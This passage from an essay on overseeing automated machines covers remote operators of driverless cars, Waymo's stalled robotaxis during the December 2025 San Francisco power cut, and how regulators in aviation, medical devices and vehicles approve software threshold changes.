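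In Germany, the remote operator is called the technical supervisor. The car proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor approves it or chooses among several. Under the Road Traffic Act, she may do so only if the car's data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. She must also contact the passengers immediately after the car puts itself in a minimal risk condition. Swiss rules also have the operator check the proposed manoeuvre, according to Kröger and Brettin, but if the car cannot move away by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

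These rules give the operator a veto over the car's proposal, which is safer than letting her steer over a delayed video link. They work less well when the car has no sensible proposal.

American companies have more freedom to decide which staff do what. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says its remote assistance staff advise the vehicles without driving them. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Senator Markey's office (2026) reports that all seven companies it questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this.

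### Remote help only where the car can still stop safely

Suppose a remote operator is guiding an automated car through roadworks that it cannot handle, and the radio link fails halfway. The operator can do nothing, and the automated driving system is in conditions that its designers excluded, so nobody can count on it to stop safely.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, propose allowing remote driving or assistance only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the remote link. They suggest a dedicated system for this, which would only have to find a reasonable place to stop, an easier task than finding a way through roadworks. Braking in a straight line would not qualify. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers judged this unsafe on an urban road because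 the car behind might hit the braking vehicle.

The main advantage is that the manufacturer no longer has to prove that the mobile network will never fail, which it can't do because it doesn't control the masts. The main drawback is that remote staff can no longer take the car anywhere it can't go alone. The places where a car most needs help are often those where a safe stop is hardest to design. The car must also detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions, which it may fail to do. Brettin and colleagues mention possible exceptions, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster, but say that these need further study.

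They illustrate the idea with an example but do not test it on a road. It is still a sensible minimum. It would ensure that a car can stop when it loses its operator, but not that an operator will be available to get the car moving again.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

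Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a vehicle first asks remote staff to confirm that it may go and waits for an answer. The wait works like a fallback to a standstill, with that answer as the exit condition. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

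The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
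| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo vehicle delays by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stopped vehicles | SFMTA |

Suspending the service did not clear the vehicles already waiting, which still needed an answer or a tow. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported this figure as more than 1,500 vehicles, but it counts stops, and there were nearly two for each vehicle in the area.

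The figure is a poor measure of the harm because it includes stops for ordinary congestion, as Waymo points out, and counts a two-minute stop the same as a fifty-minute one. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its filing. The company had at first withheld even the number of stops, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

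SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. First responders moved vehicles themselves in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of two. The city concedes that its records are incomplete and that it can't fully separate the effects of the vehicles from those of the power cut.

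Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the individual cars, since each followed its rule, but the rule depended on someone answering promptly.

Waymo made several changes afterwards:

- An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly.
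- Staff can mark a region as having a power cut, so that vehicles there make fewer requests.
- Hotline dispatchers receive more training, and staff sort operational problems by urgency.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes Waymo's head of product management as telling a city hearing in March 2026 that vehicles would not need to ask remote staff about dark traffic lights during a regional power cut. Waymo would not tell the hearing how many staff it had added. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required companies to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

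The new rule may well be better, but there is little public evidence that it is. Waymo says that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Remote staff had confirmed some of those crossings, so not all of them show how a vehicle performs when it decides alone. Waymo's filing does not include how often staff told a vehicle to wait when it would otherwise have gone, which would be a more useful figure.

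### When one cause stops many machines

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). This is enough if vehicles need help at different times. If each of 829 vehicles independently has a 1% chance of needing help in a given minute, about eight will need it on average, and 40 will almost never need it at once. This calculation doesn't apply during a power cut, because the vehicles' chances of needing help are no longer independent.

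Suppose vehicles send 100 requests a minute and the staff can clear 40. The backlog grows by 60 a minute, so after 10 minutes 600 vehicles are waiting, and the next one will wait 600/40 = 15 minutes. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another half hour to clear.

That calculation assumes a very large fleet. In a smaller one, the queue stops growing because waiting vehicles send no new requests. If 829 vehicles would send 100 requests a minute when all are moving, and the staff can handle 40 a minute, the queue levels off with 40% of the vehicles moving and the other 60%, about 500, stopped for around 12 minutes each. These rates are invented, but the result would be similar for any fleet whose staff can handle only 40% of its requests.

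Hiring for the worst hour would take two and a half times as many staff, most of whom would have little to do on other days. Cutting requests is cheaper, but the large fleet's queue would still grow even if they were halved to 50 a minute. The most effective measure is to make one decision for every vehicle with the same problem, as in Waymo's regional marking. It also carries the greatest risk, because a wrong decision affects all those vehicles at once.

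The order in which vehicles are released also matters. In a commentary for Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, Smith noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive may release a vehicle that is still blocked while an ambulance waits behind a different one.

The same cause can also prevent people from helping. The power cut affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Each vehicle therefore needs a rule for when nobody answers, such as trying to pull over clear of the junction after 60 seconds. Delivery robots would have a similar problem if interference with satellite signals stopped all of them on the same afternoon.

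San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety issue for its new rules. The city has the stronger argument, since a company can approve a stop as safe for one vehicle without considering what happens when 500 vehicles stop.

### Who approves a new threshold

Waymo announced its update within days of the power cut. The United States has no type approval for vehicles, so Waymo did not need federal approval before changing how its cars handle dark traffic lights. NHTSA can require a recall later if the software proves defective. The rules are stricter for aviation, medical devices, and vehicles in much of the rest of the world.

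In American aviation, a manufacturer must classify each change to an approved design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and the FAA lets the manufacturer approve it by an agreed method. A new threshold for a function that moves the flight controls would normally be major, so the manufacturer would have to submit data and tests for approval. The FAA can also order a change through an airworthiness directive.

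The manufacturer of a high-risk medical device such as a pacemaker generally needs the FDA's approval before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, American law has also allowed the FDA to approve certain future changes together with the device, under a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks that plans for devices that use AI describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks.

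For example, a hypothetical plan for an insulin pump might let the company raise the pressure at which the pump reports a blockage by up to 10%. The company would first have to test the new pressure setting on 10,000 hours of pump records and show that the pump would miss no more real blockages than before. If the test succeeded, the company could release the change without a new application, though a 15% increase would still require one. Such a plan suits a threshold that engineers expect to adjust, but it would not have covered the ACCOLADE battery fault, which nobody had foreseen.

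UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates for vehicles in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU. A manufacturer needs a software update management system, which an authority assesses and certifies for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects an approved function. If it does, the manufacturer needs the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. An inspector can use the relevant software's identification number to check what a car has installed. For automated lane keeping, no approval under this process could shorten the 10-second wait after a takeover request, because Regulation No. 157 sets that minimum.

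All three systems share a weakness, which is that the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change is important enough for the regulator to examine. Key certification engineers at the FAA said they had not known that Boeing widened MCAS in 2016. An outside auditor should therefore also sample the changes that a company has classified as minor.

### Fast correction and new faults

Boeing was still correcting the MCAS software when the second 737 MAX crashed, so a faster correction might have prevented that crash. But a quick release would have left another problem in place. In June 2019, while the fleet was grounded, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a flight computer fault could still move the stabiliser and that recovery might take too long. Boeing then redesigned the software to use both flight computers.

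A review is worth the delay if it prevents more harm than the old rule causes in the meantime. Suppose the old rule causes one harmful event every 10 days, and the update has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a fault that would cause 100 harmful events before anyone noticed. Releasing the update without a review would then cause 5 harmful events on average. If a review would certainly find the fault, it is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 50 days.

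Releasing the update to 5% of the fleet first would cut the 100 events to 5 and the average to 0.25, so a review would be worthwhile only if it took less than two and a half days. A staged release works if the fault appears in ordinary use, but a trial in a normal week reveals almost nothing about a rule for power cuts. Waymo could learn more by running its recordings of 20 December through the new software.

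How long a review can safely take also depends on whether the company can stop using the system in the meantime. Airlines can ground aircraft, and a robotaxi company can keep its cars out of an area without power, so a long review is expensive but leads to few injuries. A pacemaker has to keep working during the review, so delay can harm patients. Rushing is still risky, because a hasty change may itself need correcting, as Boston Scientific's first ACCOLADE update did.

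A mistake does less harm when it can be reversed quickly. In November 2025, regulators ordered urgent work on Airbus A320-family aircraft after one had pitched down without a command. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially at risk. Most could be fixed by reinstalling an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, far less time than writing and approving new software would have taken. Airlines had dealt with nearly all of the aircraft within days.

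### What a change record needs

An event record shows what a machine did under a rule, but the reason that rule was in force is in the change record. This invented example covers the delivery robot's move from rule 12 to rule 13, which raised the persistence time from 2 seconds to 3 seconds.

| Field | Entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | 180 of 200 stops in May were beside one glass-fronted building, with the robot correctly placed | A later engineer reverses the change without knowing what it fixed |
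| Evidence | Event records of all 200 stops, checked against a street map | Nobody can tell whether the reason was true |
| Approver | The head of the safety board, who did not propose the change | Nobody answers for the extra 1.5 metres before each stop |
| Test results | Replay removes 150 of the 180 false stops; the robot stops for all 300 injected faults | Nobody can tell whether the company looked for missed activations |
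| Date | First robot on 3 June, last robot on 9 June, with a time for each | An auditor judges a stop on 5 June by the wrong rule |
| Way back | Rule 12 stays on every robot, and the duty engineer can restore it in ten minutes | A bad rule stays in force while engineers write another |

Regulation No. 156 already requires much of this, including the purpose of each update, the functions it affects and confirmation that it passed its tests. For wireless updates, it also requires that the car be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state if the installation fails. This safeguard does not help when an update installs correctly but contains a bad threshold.

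The company should decide beforehand what would make it return to rule 12, such as one collision or two missed activations in a week. At night, the duty engineer should be able to restore the rule without consulting anyone, because the board has already approved it. Doing so becomes unsafe once a later change, such as a new camera, alters the readings the rule depends on. Whoever records a later change should therefore note whether rule 12 still works.
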